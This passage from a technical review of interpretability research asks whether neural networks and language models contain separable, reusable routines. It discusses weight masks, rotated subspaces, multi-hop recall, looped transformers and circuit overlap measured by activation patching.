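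| Level | What Q may do | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Sort neurons into blocks | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | Rotate | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | Rotate, stretch and shear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus networks already have boundaries between neurons, and rotation sharpens them. In the tanh networks, even a learned search for the best way to sort the neurons reached only 0.08, but rotation revealed a clear separation. So a network may still have separate parts even when a search finds no boundaries between its neurons.

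### How much the rotated boundaries prove

A sufficiently flexible Q might create a separation that the network doesn't have. Saha and colleagues showed convincingly that flexibility alone doesn't produce the result in the motion-and-colour networks. In their comparison, the index averaged 0.26 with the correctly trained Q, 0.010 when they trained Q on shuffled answers, and 0.0009 when they replaced each learned Q with random matrices that stretched space by the same amounts.

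The evidence from larger models is weaker. The researchers used image classifiers to separate content from style, and language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to separate syntax from meaning. Here they mostly judged a block by retrieval. They found the sentences closest to a given sentence within the syntax block, then checked whether those shared its grammar more often than its neighbours in the meaning block did. In GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, the blocks did not specialise when Q could only sort neurons, but they specialised strongly at the orthogonal and linear levels. Most of the image classifiers followed the same pattern, although in the ResNet family the separation was weak at every level.

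Retrieval shows that information about grammar and meaning lies in different directions, but not that the model uses those directions separately. The paper's abstract describes these functions as separable by ablation, yet its discussion lists behavioural tests in vision and language as a next step. The difference between containing information and using it matters in the motion-and-colour networks. One direction predicted the motion evidence well and another the colour evidence, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

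A library routine is useful because many tasks call it, but a double dissociation can't isolate a part that both tasks use, because removing it would harm both. Saha and colleagues tested two pairs of tasks that share a computation. In one pair, both tasks require comparing two stimuli, but one adds a delay between them. The index never rose above about 0.05 for either pair at the linear level, which they reasonably take as further evidence that Q doesn't show boundaries where none exist. But the index rises when parts serve only one of the two tasks, so it can't identify the shared comparison step, which is the best candidate for a reusable routine in these networks.

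The third block may hold some of this shared machinery. In the motion-and-colour networks, removing it reduced accuracy on both tasks from 87 to 72 per cent. Saha and colleagues describe its contents as shared or redundant and leave its organisation for future work.

The biggest limitation for automatic recovery is that Q needs to learn from examples of both functions. The researchers gave it the correct answers for two tasks, or sets of sentences that matched in grammar or in meaning. Weight masks, which learn an on/off choice for every weight, also need a function chosen in advance. Trying every rotation is impractical because a rotation of 256 neurons has 32,640 independent angles. The method is a good way to check a proposed boundary, but it doesn't show how software could propose one.

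### Searching without a named function

A search for rotated boundaries needs a way to recognize a good rotation without labels. In the two-neuron example, suppose a is always 0 or 6 and b is always 0 or 2. Each rotated axis then takes only two values, while each neuron takes four because it mixes a and b. This suggests searching for axes along which the data bunch together at a few values.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) uses this principle. The method rotates a layer's activations and splits them into blocks so that, within each block, every example lies as close as possible to its nearest neighbour. It starts with small blocks and merges any two that share too much information. In a toy network that stored two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, it recovered both groups almost perfectly without access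 to the features.

They then tested their method on GPT-2 Small, where other researchers had already worked out several circuits. Each of five tests changed one piece of information that a circuit relies on, such as the identity of the previous token, and measured how concentrated the effect was in a single block. On a scale where 0 means the effect is evenly spread, their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for a random rotation.

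This is progress on searching without labels, but the blocks resemble a program's variables more than its routines. Huang and Hahn also compare them to variables, each of which can hold one of many values. They propose using the model's weights to work out which blocks each attention head reads from and writes to, which would be a step towards finding routines. Other researchers try to split the weights into parameter components. Rotation alone would also miss cases like the motion-and-colour networks, where the functions separated only after Q stretched and sheared the space.

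In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) returned to grouping individual neurons. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, on ten million prompts and estimated which MLP neurons most influenced each prediction. They linked neurons that were influential together more often than chance would predict, then searched the resulting graph for tightly linked communities. Filan and colleagues used a similar approach, but linked neurons by weights, which are a weaker reason to group them than joint influence on a prediction.

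They then tested each community on new prompts. Removing it had to change the prediction, and keeping it had to preserve the prediction even when they removed nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers. After "an", one community of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that begin with a vowel. For example, the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" is "essential", but without the six neurons it is "crucial". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", keeping only ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers largely preserved the predictions. The ten were these six and four others that are active almost everywhere. Removing any one of the six does almost no damage because the others compensate, so tests on single neurons would probably have missed the group.

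Some communities are also close to reusable. One group of 42 neurons supports explicit multiplication, prime factorisation and converting kilometres to miles. The researchers did not have to specify these tasks before the search, but they added about 500,000 prompts aimed at behaviours that small groups of neurons were already known to produce.

Neurons work well here, although sorting them failed to separate syntax from meaning in GPT-2 XL. The models and tests differ, but the breadth of the functions may explain more of the contrast. Choosing a word to follow "an" is one narrow task, while syntax covers a huge number of tasks, which could easily share neurons with other functions.

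The communities cover only a small part of what the model does. On 10.3 per cent of new prompts, a community could account for the contribution of at least one layer to the prediction. The figure falls to 3.3 per cent for at least twelve of the model's 32 layers. Shilov and colleagues think that some of the remaining computation may not depend on small groups of neurons, and that their search may have missed some groups. They can't yet say how much each possibility explains.

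## When a network needs the same operation twice, does it learn it once?

A programmer who has to add two pairs of numbers writes one addition function and calls it twice. A network could likewise send both pairs through the same weights, or it could learn addition twice in different places. Clustering can't show which happened, because two copies of one routine look as separate as two different routines. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained small networks on tasks where they knew which operations were needed and how often.

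### How a weight mask works

To make a weight mask, the researchers freeze a trained network's weights and pick a target task, such as solving only the addition examples. They then train the mask to switch off as many weights as possible while the network still does that task. The weights that stay on are the candidate routine.

An on/off choice is awkward to train, because training works by small adjustments. The method therefore gives each weight a score l and keeps the weight with probability σ(l) = 1/(1 + e^(−l)), which starts at 0.9. At each training step it draws two random numbers between 0 and 1, U₁ and U₂, and computes:

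s = σ(l − log(log U₁ / log U₂))

The network uses the weight unchanged if s is above 0.5 and sets it to zero otherwise. To adjust l, the method treats the network as if it had used s itself, which varies smoothly. Training minimises the error on the target task plus a penalty, α Σ l. The penalty lowers the scores of weights the task doesn't need, while the task error keeps the other scores from falling. The final mask keeps every weight whose probability is above 0.5.

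The result depends on α. A weak penalty leaves unnecessary weights in the mask and makes two tasks seem to share more than they do, while a strong one removes weights that the task needs. Csordás and colleagues raised the penalty until accuracy on the full task began to fall, then lowered it slightly. The masks were stable. In an image network, two masks trained separately for the same target shared 93 per cent of their combined weights.

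Inverting a mask turns it into an ablation of the candidate routine.

### Addition, multiplication and double addition

One experiment tested whether different functions use different weights. The network added or multiplied two numbers and gave the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input specified which to perform. In a feedforward network, where data passes once from input to output, the mask for addition kept accuracy at 100 per cent on addition but reduced it to zero on multiplication. When the extra input specified multiplication, the masked network usually added.

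The ablations showed a less clear separation. Removing the addition weights cut accuracy on addition to 13 per cent, but also cut accuracy on multiplication to 69 per cent. Removing the multiplication weights, which were almost four times as numerous, left both at 20 per cent or less. In an LSTM, a recurrent network that applies the same weights at every time step, removing either set almost destroyed both operations. So the networks specialised to some extent, mostly in their middle layers, but neither contained an adder and a multiplier that could be cleanly separated.

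The other experiment tested reuse. The network received four numbers and had to produce a + b and c + d, again keeping only the last two digits. Each sum had its own input and output units. A feedforward network can't put two pairs through the same weights at once, so the researchers gave it one pair at a time and set the other to zero. They ran the LSTM both with one pair at a time and with both pairs at once. Guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time.

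| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | None | 100% | 100% |
| Feedforward | Those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | Those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | Those for c + d | 99% | 2% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | Those for a + b | 4% | 96% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | Those for c + d | 99% | 3% |

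The feedforward network still got c + d right 94 per cent of the time after the weights for a + b were removed. If both sums had used one adder, c + d would have failed too, so the network had learned addition twice. The LSTM also didn't share an adder between the sums, which is more striking because it could have used the same one at different time steps.

The 20 per cent accuracy that remains on a + b is well above chance, so the mask missed something in the network that could add a and b. In a follow-up, Csordás and colleagues kept all the input and output weights and removed the masked weights only from the middle layers. Accuracy stayed around 90 per cent on both sums, including the one whose weights they had removed. The middle layers apparently hold several overlapping ways to add, and a mask finds one that is sufficient. The researchers leave the cause open.

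A mask might also miss sharing that was there. To check, the researchers copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, so that the middle layers couldn't distinguish the pairs. The masks then showed almost complete sharing in those layers. This suggests that the method can detect sharing, and it shows that a network with one shared adder was possible, although training hadn't produced one.

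Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the obstacle to sharing. To share an adder, the network must deliver c and d in the format the adder uses for a and b, then send the answer to a different output. A program has separate instructions for moving data and for changing it, but a standard network does both at once with its weights, so learning to move a number without altering its format is hard. Their experiments don't prove this explanation, but it fits the copied-weights check, where sharing appeared as soon as the formats matched.

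A network that learned to read handwritten digits also shared few weights between tasks, each of which scrambled the pixels differently. Each task got a new first layer, which could in principle have undone the scramble and passed the image to the old layers. But tasks shared less than 20 per cent of their weights until the network ran out of unused ones. Sharing in the later layers rose considerably when the researchers biased new masks towards weights already in use, though that requires knowing in advance what should be shared.

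### Separate subroutines in vision and language

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used masks on larger networks and reached a more encouraging conclusion. They asked whether a network that learns a compound rule breaks it into simpler ones, which they call subroutines. In one task, the network sees four images and has to pick the odd one out. In three, one shape is inside another and touches it. The fourth breaks one or both conditions. A network could solve this by checking "inside" and "contact" separately, or by storing a template of the whole combination.

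The researchers trained a network on the compound rule, froze it, and trained a mask to select a subnetwork that computes "inside" and ignores "contact". They tested this subnetwork on two sets of examples, one where the odd image failed only on "inside" and another where it failed only on "contact". They then removed the subnetwork from the full network and ran both tests on what remained. If the network computes the two conditions separately, the subnetwork should do better on "inside", and the rest of the network should do better on "contact".

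They also combined each of these conditions with the number of shapes, and used two image networks, ResNet-50 and a wider version of it. For language, they trained BERT-Small, a four-layer transformer, to pick out the sentence with mismatched grammar, such as a plural subject with a singular verb. The subroutines for this task were to determine whether each of the two words was singular or plural.

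In all 16 combinations of network, task and subroutine, the masked part was better at its own subroutine than at the other. Masks could also find such parts in untrained networks with random weights, so this result is limited evidence. The ablations are more informative because random networks did not show the expected pattern. In the trained networks, the difference between the two tests after ablation was statistically significant in eight of the 16 cases. ResNet-50 seemed to keep "inside" and "number" separate when it learned them together, but when it learned "number" with "contact", only "contact" appeared as a distinct part.

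Two details make the parts look less like library routines. The researchers chose the mask settings that maximised the ablation difference on a validation set, which made them more likely to find separation. The parts could also be large. In two of the three ResNet-50 models trained on "number" and "contact", the mask for "contact" kept between 6 and 8 million of the 19 million weights it covered.

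Pretraining helped in language but not in vision. When BERT-Small started from weights already trained on general text, its subroutines separated more reliably and could be much smaller. The smallest masks for judging a singular subject kept about 8,500 of 12.8 million weights, compared with about 324,000 in models trained from scratch. Perhaps the model had already learned a compact way to represent grammatical number from general text. The name "judges the subject" is less certain, because the subject was always the second word of the sentence, and a routine that checked the second word would do equally well.

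Lepori and colleagues present their result as an extension of the earlier work, and the two are compatible. Their tasks never needed the same rule twice, so they tested whether different functions are separable, not whether a network reuses one. The double-addition network would do well on their test because it learned two adders. A part that both functions use can't improve the result on this test, or on Saha and colleagues' test for double dissociations.

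### Why depth forces a transformer to keep copies

The double-addition networks could have shared the operation but didn't learn to, whereas in some cases a standard transformer can't share an operation at all. Csordás and colleagues give the example of a × b + c × d, where the two multiplications don't depend on each other, so one layer can do both at different token positions. In a × b × c, however, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, which needs its own multiplier.

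This is much like inlining, except that a compiler copies one original, while a network has to learn each copy from examples that require it. A routine might therefore work in early layers and be missing or incomplete in later ones.

The restriction applies only to what a model computes before it writes its next token. A standard transformer can reuse the same weights by writing out its reasoning. If it writes down the result of a × b, that text passes through all the layers from the beginning, and the early multiplier can work on it.

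### Two-step questions

Factual questions can test the depth argument in real language models. Completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires two look-ups, or hops, first from the song to John Lennon and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. If early layers do the first look-up, the model needs the fact about Lennon's spouse in later layers too.

In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues looked for this order in six LLaMA and Pythia models. They inserted the model's internal state from a given layer into a different prompt that asks for a description, and checked whose name the model produced. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, the intermediate person first became readable at around layer 8 on average, and the final answer at around layer 17.

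They then took questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts separately. They copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue. For 32 to 66 per cent of these questions, depending on the model and the token, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. This suggests that the early layers had something the later ones lacked. But the figures are upper limits, because they tried many pairs and counted a success if any worked. Copying a state back also gives the model more layers of computation, which may sometimes have been what it needed, rather than a fact missing from the later layers.

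*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence from an eight-layer transformer trained on invented facts. The model learned every fact individually, but saw only some of them combined into two-step questions. It could answer a new two-step question if the second fact had already appeared as a second step in training. If it had seen that fact only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long training continued.

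According to their analysis, the model fails these questions because its upper layers are not trained to look up facts. When the model answers a one-step question, its lower layers find the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into an output, a step that a linear formula can reproduce almost perfectly. Training the upper layers to look up the same facts from internal states substantially improved performance on the failed questions, which suggests that the model had needed to learn the facts again at a different depth.

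The results are less clear-cut for large models trained on ordinary text. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied simple questions such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They let only selected layers process the name and, for the other layers, substituted activations for another person, such as Bill Gates. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Most also had at least one alternative set of layers, usually deeper, that could retrieve the same answer. So a fact is not always confined to the early layers, and models seem to have some of the duplication that the depth argument predicts. The alternatives may not be copies of one routine, though, because the experiment tests whether the layers retrieve the answer, not how they do it.

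The results of the hops also don't always appear in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the result of a later hop is often easier to read at the final token than the result of an earlier one, even in shallow layers. It attributes this partly to recall that skips the intermediate entity. A model that skips this entity isn't performing two look-ups in sequence, so its success is weak evidence for or against its having two copies of a look-up routine.

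A fact can also be present in a form that the next step can't use. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) examined 1,302 facts stored in Qwen2.5-7B about the people who wrote particular works. After "was written by", the author's name was among the model's ten leading candidates at layer 26 for 78 per cent of the works. In "The person who wrote … died in", the name almost never appeared where the model needed it as an intermediate result. Inserting the model's own representation of the author there raised accuracy from 27 to 39 per cent. A linear conversion learned from half the authors did not help with the other half, which makes a single faulty "find the author" routine an unlikely explanation.

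Storage can't be the only problem, because two-step questions are hard even when the prompt contains all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompts gave three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. Without writing out the steps, none of the models reliably did better than guessing among three answers.

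### Running the same layers again

An obvious remedy for having separate weights at each depth is to use the same weights more than once. A looped transformer does this by feeding the output of a block of layers back into the block. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, writes the basic step as h_(r+1) = F_θ(h_r), where h is the model's internal state and the weights θ stay the same on every pass. *LoopCD* (2026) describes the language model Huginn-0125, which executes 132 layers while storing only eight, because it has two opening layers, four middle layers that each run 32 times, and two closing layers.

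*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether looping lets a model use a fact at both depths. The researchers trained a four-layer block on 40,000 invented facts and withheld 5 per cent of them from all two-step training questions. The block learned to combine the withheld facts when it ran two or more times, but not when it ran once. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which has as many layers of computation as two passes through the block, never scored above zero on them. The improvement therefore comes from the shared weights, not the extra depth. Zhang and colleagues also got their model to answer all types of two-step question by making its top four layers share weights with its bottom four.

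Shared weights were not enough in a harder test. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used two sets of 500 invented entities and trained a looped model on two-step questions about only one set. The model answered 71 per cent of new questions about that set but only 8 per cent about the other, although it had learned all the individual facts. Fu, Guo and colleagues point out that Kohli and colleagues withheld far fewer facts, all from within a single set, which probably explains their better result.

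The model's first look-up was working: after one pass, it assigned a probability of almost 1 to the correct intermediate entity. But on the first pass the block reads the clean vector for an entity in the input, and the state it passed to itself for the next pass pointed in a rather different direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 would be the same direction). When Fu and colleagues mixed this state about equally with the clean vector for the entity the model had identified, accuracy on both sets rose to nearly 100 per cent without further training.

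This is the best support so far for the routing explanation that Csordás and colleagues proposed. The model had learned the look-up routine and ran it twice, but the first run's output was in the wrong format to be the second run's input. In compiled code, a calling convention prevents this problem. Fu and colleagues' DiscoLoop architecture does something similar by adding a clean version of the decoded result between passes, and it learned both sets almost perfectly. In ordinary language models with 440 million parameters, the same change raised the average score on seven benchmarks only from 49.3 to 50.5, so either fixing the format matters much less there or the benchmarks seldom depend on it.

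Looped language models seem to repeat their work. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared attention patterns across passes in four of them. Each layer's pattern was most similar to its own pattern on other passes, and a single pass often went through the same stages as a whole standard model. Huginn-0125 was an exception, with stages unlike those of any standard model they knew. In three of the four models, the internal state also settled quickly, so later passes reused the weights mostly to repeat a computation on nearly the same input, which is quite different from calling a function on new data.

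A pass through the loop also doesn't necessarily correspond to one step of a task, because it updates every token position at once (*Beyond the Training Horizon*, 2026). Each pass reruns the whole block, not just one routine inside it. Software searching a looped model would have fewer duplicate copies to match, but it would still have to find where each routine begins and ends within the block.

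## Do language models use the same components for different tasks?

Two tasks could use the same attention head or MLP block, even though a standard transformer can't reuse a layer's weights at another depth. For example, a head that copies a word from earlier in the text might supply a name in one task and a colour in another. To look for such cases, researchers find a circuit for each task separately and then compare the circuits' components.

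### Finding a circuit by patching

Activation patching uses two nearly identical inputs with different answers. In an example from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), Matthew and Robert have been at school together. One version ends with "Robert gave a ring to", so the next word should be "Matthew". The other ends with "Matthew gave a ring to", so the next word should be "Robert". The researcher runs the model on the first version and stores its activations, then runs it on the second but replaces one attention head's output with the stored one. If the model's scores shift towards "Matthew", that head carries information that matters for the answer.

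A patched head may affect the answer directly or by changing what later heads do. Path patching separates these effects by holding every later component except one chosen receiver at its unpatched value. Researchers usually begin with the final output as the receiver and find the heads that affect it most. They then make those heads the receivers and work backwards through the model.

All this takes at least one run for every component, which becomes expensive in a large model. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects at once from gradients. If L is a measure of the model's answer, a is a component's activation on the original input and a′ is its activation on the altered one, then:

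estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Two forward runs and one backward pass give the estimate for every component. But the formula assumes that L changes at a constant rate from a to a′, which is often wrong. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with real patching and found a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27). The estimates were typically about twice as large as the real effects.

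The formula fails badly when an effect levels off. Suppose L rises by the same amount as a until a reaches 1, then stays flat, and that a is 3 on the original input and 0 on the altered one. Patching would lower L by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the formula estimates no effect. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a remedy, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. With five points, at a = 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the estimate is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, much closer to the true value of −1.

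### Names and coloured objects

The task with Matthew and Robert is called indirect-object identification, or IOI. Other researchers had already found a circuit for it in GPT-2 Small, and Merullo and colleagues found much the same circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium. Some heads first detect that one name, here Robert, appears twice. Inhibition heads then write a signal that steers later heads, called mover heads, away from that name. The mover heads attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

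The second task describes three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Its subject matter differs from the first task's, but both require the model to choose one of several items in the text and copy it. GPT-2 Medium begins the same way, by detecting that "pencil" appears twice. "Content-gatherer" heads then collect information about which object the question concerns and steer the mover heads towards the right colour.

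Merullo and colleagues selected the most important 2 per cent of heads at each stage. The two circuits contain 32 heads in total and share 25 of them, or 78 per cent. Of the other seven, IOI uses the three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to, and the colour task uses the three content-gatherers.

Shared heads could do different things in the two tasks, so the researchers also tested whether the heads interact in the same way. GPT-2 Medium answers only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions correctly, although it always names one of the three colours. Its inhibition heads are active, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of focusing on the wrong ones. When the researchers forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent and the model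 made no new mistakes.

This jump is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers in effect gave the model the answer by marking the wrong colours. Changing the negative mover alone raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent, which is unsurprising for a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Changing the inhibition heads alone was more informative. Accuracy rose to 81.5 per cent, and the mover heads, which the researchers had not changed, responded as expected from the IOI circuit. They attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. This is good evidence that inhibition and copying form a unit that works on very different inputs.

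Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't use this unit properly by itself because the inhibition heads act too early. These heads are in layers 12 and 13, and the content-gatherers, in layers 11 to 13, may not have finished collecting the question by then. If so, this is another case where a model has a useful part at the wrong depth.

The researchers chose the colour task because it seemed to need a similar strategy to IOI, so the 78 per cent overlap is not typical. The circuit for completing a range of years with a later year has 18 components, of which it shares three with IOI and four with the colour task. The circuit for naming capital cities has 16 components and shares four with each task, all of them mover heads. The overlap between IOI and the colour task also shrinks in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, five are the same in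 GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of the XL heads still behaved as movers in both tasks, so different heads may carry out a similar process. A head that appears in two circuits may not have the same role in both.

### Six tasks in five models

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared six tasks that mostly have no obvious procedure in common: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

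For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every component with EAP-IG and kept the top 10 per cent. A task's circuit consists of the components kept in at least half of the examples. They then repeated this with individual MLP neurons instead of whole components. They also tried a second scoring method, relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal designed to conserve total attribution from layer to layer.

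Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. It is high if the model relies on the same parts for every example.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two tasks' circuits as the number of units in both divided by the number in at least one. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit and another task's circuit share 20 components on average, with four only in the addition circuit and three only in the other. The index is about 20/(20 + 4 + 3) = 0.74, compared with about 0.05 for two random sets of this size. For neurons in the same model, the averages are 25 shared, 826 only in the addition circuit and 2,413 only in the other, so the index is less than 0.01.

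The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when the researchers remove its own circuit, minus the average accuracy it loses when they remove each of the other five circuits. For example, if removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points and removing each of the others lowers it by 20 points on average, the gap is 40 points.

| Units and scoring method | Median reuse within a task | Mean specificity gap |
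|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

A task's circuit contains nearly the same components from one example to the next, but removing them harms the task no more than removing another task's circuit does. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their tasks, but few of their neurons recur from example to example. The pattern was similar when the researchers set the removed units to their average activations instead of zero.

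The measured overlap between circuits depends partly on how large the components are. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads but only 26 MLP blocks, each with 9,216 neurons. The circuit that EAP-IG finds for addition consists entirely of MLP blocks and includes nearly all of them. Any two circuits that each include nearly all the MLP blocks must overlap heavily, even if the two tasks use different neurons within those blocks.

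The low reuse of neurons doesn't prove that a model has no common procedure for a task either. Removing the neurons that recur in IOI leaves accuracy on IOI unchanged, so the important neurons must be among those that don't recur. Li and Subramani found the same with features in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the features that recur across examples had no effect, but removing each example's own top features made the correct name far less probable. They conclude that the recurring features represent the wording of the prompt, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A routine that handles many names could well produce this pattern, since the values of its variables would change even if the operation didn't.

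These features came from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. In this model, features were much like neurons in both consistency and specificity. Mean reuse was 17.3 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for neurons and at least 91 per cent on every task for components. The specificity gap was 28.3 per cent of a task's normal accuracy, compared with 29.7 per cent for neurons and about zero for components. Feature circuits had the advantage of being about ten times smaller than neuron circuits.

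Of the six tasks, addition came closest to having its own components. Reuse was 41 per cent for its features and 4 per cent for its neurons. In another test, Li and Subramani removed the components that were in one task's circuit but not in a second task's. Removing those exclusive to addition destroyed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent of the accuracy on other tasks, across the five models. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

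The circuits depended more on the method used to find them than on the task. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP have an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks have an index of 0.56. EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks, which inflates the second figure, but the comparison is still a serious problem for treating a circuit as a description of how a model does a task.

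However, EAP-IG seems to be better than RelP at finding components that the model needs, even if the model needs most of them for everything. Removing an EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy on a task more than removing a random set of the same size did, by an average of 56 per cent of normal accuracy. For RelP circuits, the average difference was only 11 per cent.

### Shared routines and general infrastructure

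If the circuits for two tasks include the same MLP block, the block may perform one operation that both tasks require. It may also do something that all text requires, such as converting tokens into a more useful representation, much as programs that do different things can contain the same compiler start-up code. Or it may contain two unrelated mechanisms, one for each task, which is quite possible in a block with thousands of neurons and even more features. The Jaccard index is the same in all three cases, so it can't show whether the tasks share a specific operation.

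Li and Subramani looked more closely at Llama-3.2-3B, where 17 components appear in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen of them are MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and their functions are still unknown. The other three are attention heads. One, in layer 4, gives 76 per cent of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Researchers call such heads attention sinks, and some think they are mostly idle. Another, in layer 9, divides its attention between that marker and the prompt.

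The third head, in layer 15, directs 74 per cent of its attention to the body of the prompt, especially to the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in IOI. This could be a general routine for fetching the information a task depends on, but an attention pattern shows only where a head reads from, not what it does with the information.

The specificity gap would be close to zero whether the six tasks shared a routine or only general infrastructure, so it can't settle which they share. For the same reason, a double dissociation can't isolate a part that both tasks use.

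Under the heading "Reuse as a feature, not a bug", Li and Subramani suggest that training may lead models to develop reusable operations, which may help them generalise. In-context learning, where a model picks up a task from its prompt, probably works because the model can apply the same retrieval operations to new material. On this view, the shared components deserve study in their own right. The idea is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. They suggest that future work could do so by checking whether high reuse on one task predicts success on related ones.

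A convincing case for a shared routine would need to show that removing it harms the tasks expected to use it and not the others. It would also need to show that changing the routine's output alters later components in a predictable way. Merullo and colleagues showed this effect on later components. They also had two comparison tasks that use mostly different circuits, but they did not check whether removing the shared heads harms those tasks.

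It would also help to compare how two tasks use a component, not only whether both use it. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with gradients, which show how changing a component's weights would affect each task. The method finds the main directions of each task's gradients and scores how far the two sets agree, from 0 if they are at right angles to 1 if one contains the other. Across twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, early attention was broadly common to all tasks, while some parts of late layers served narrower families of tasks.

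The method doesn't need altered prompts, which is an advantage because different alterations can produce different circuits for the same task. But both models are very small, and the researchers had to specify the families of tasks in advance. Agreement between gradients is also only indirect evidence that a component performs the same operation in both tasks.

### Overlap within broad domains

Neurons seem specific to single tasks in Li and Subramani's results, but only two of their six tasks, both sets of science questions, are closely related. The neuron circuits for those two tasks overlapped, with a Jaccard index between 0.35 and 0.56 depending on the model. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits for related tasks generally overlap, using 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The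 tasks cover language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, which neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain.

For each task, they used attribution patching to find the most important 0.1 per cent of MLP neurons. The average Jaccard index was 12.9 per cent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for two tasks in different domains. Because the sets are equal in size, this means that two tasks share about 23 per cent of their most important neurons if they are in the same domain and about 6 per cent if they are not. Both figures are far above the roughly 0.1 per cent that two random sets would share.

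To test whether the neurons affected performance, Han and colleagues disrupted the top neurons for one task while the model performed another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not. Language showed the clearest separation, with a drop of 20.4 points on other language tasks and less than 0.5 elsewhere. Social reasoning showed the weakest, with drops of 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 outside it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

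These drops are larger than simply removing the neurons would cause, because the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its value on an altered prompt that has a different answer, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When they set the formal-reasoning neurons in Qwen2.5-32B to their average activations instead, the drop on other formal tasks was 8.0 points rather than 32.9, still much larger than the 0.6-point drop on other domains.

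Tasks in one domain also tend to use similar words, which could produce overlap without any shared reasoning. Han and colleagues give two good reasons to doubt this explanation. First, they ran the same analysis on GPT-2 Small, which captures some word meaning but fails the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from the rest but not the three types of reasoning from one another. Second, they tried to recover the four domains by grouping tasks automatically. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, while the best grouping by similarity of wording or meaning scored 0.39.

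A domain such as physical reasoning is too broad to be a routine, but some pairs of tasks within a domain are more promising. The models used many of the same neurons for arithmetic problems in digits and in words, so those neurons may take part in the arithmetic itself. It would be worth finding out what they compute.

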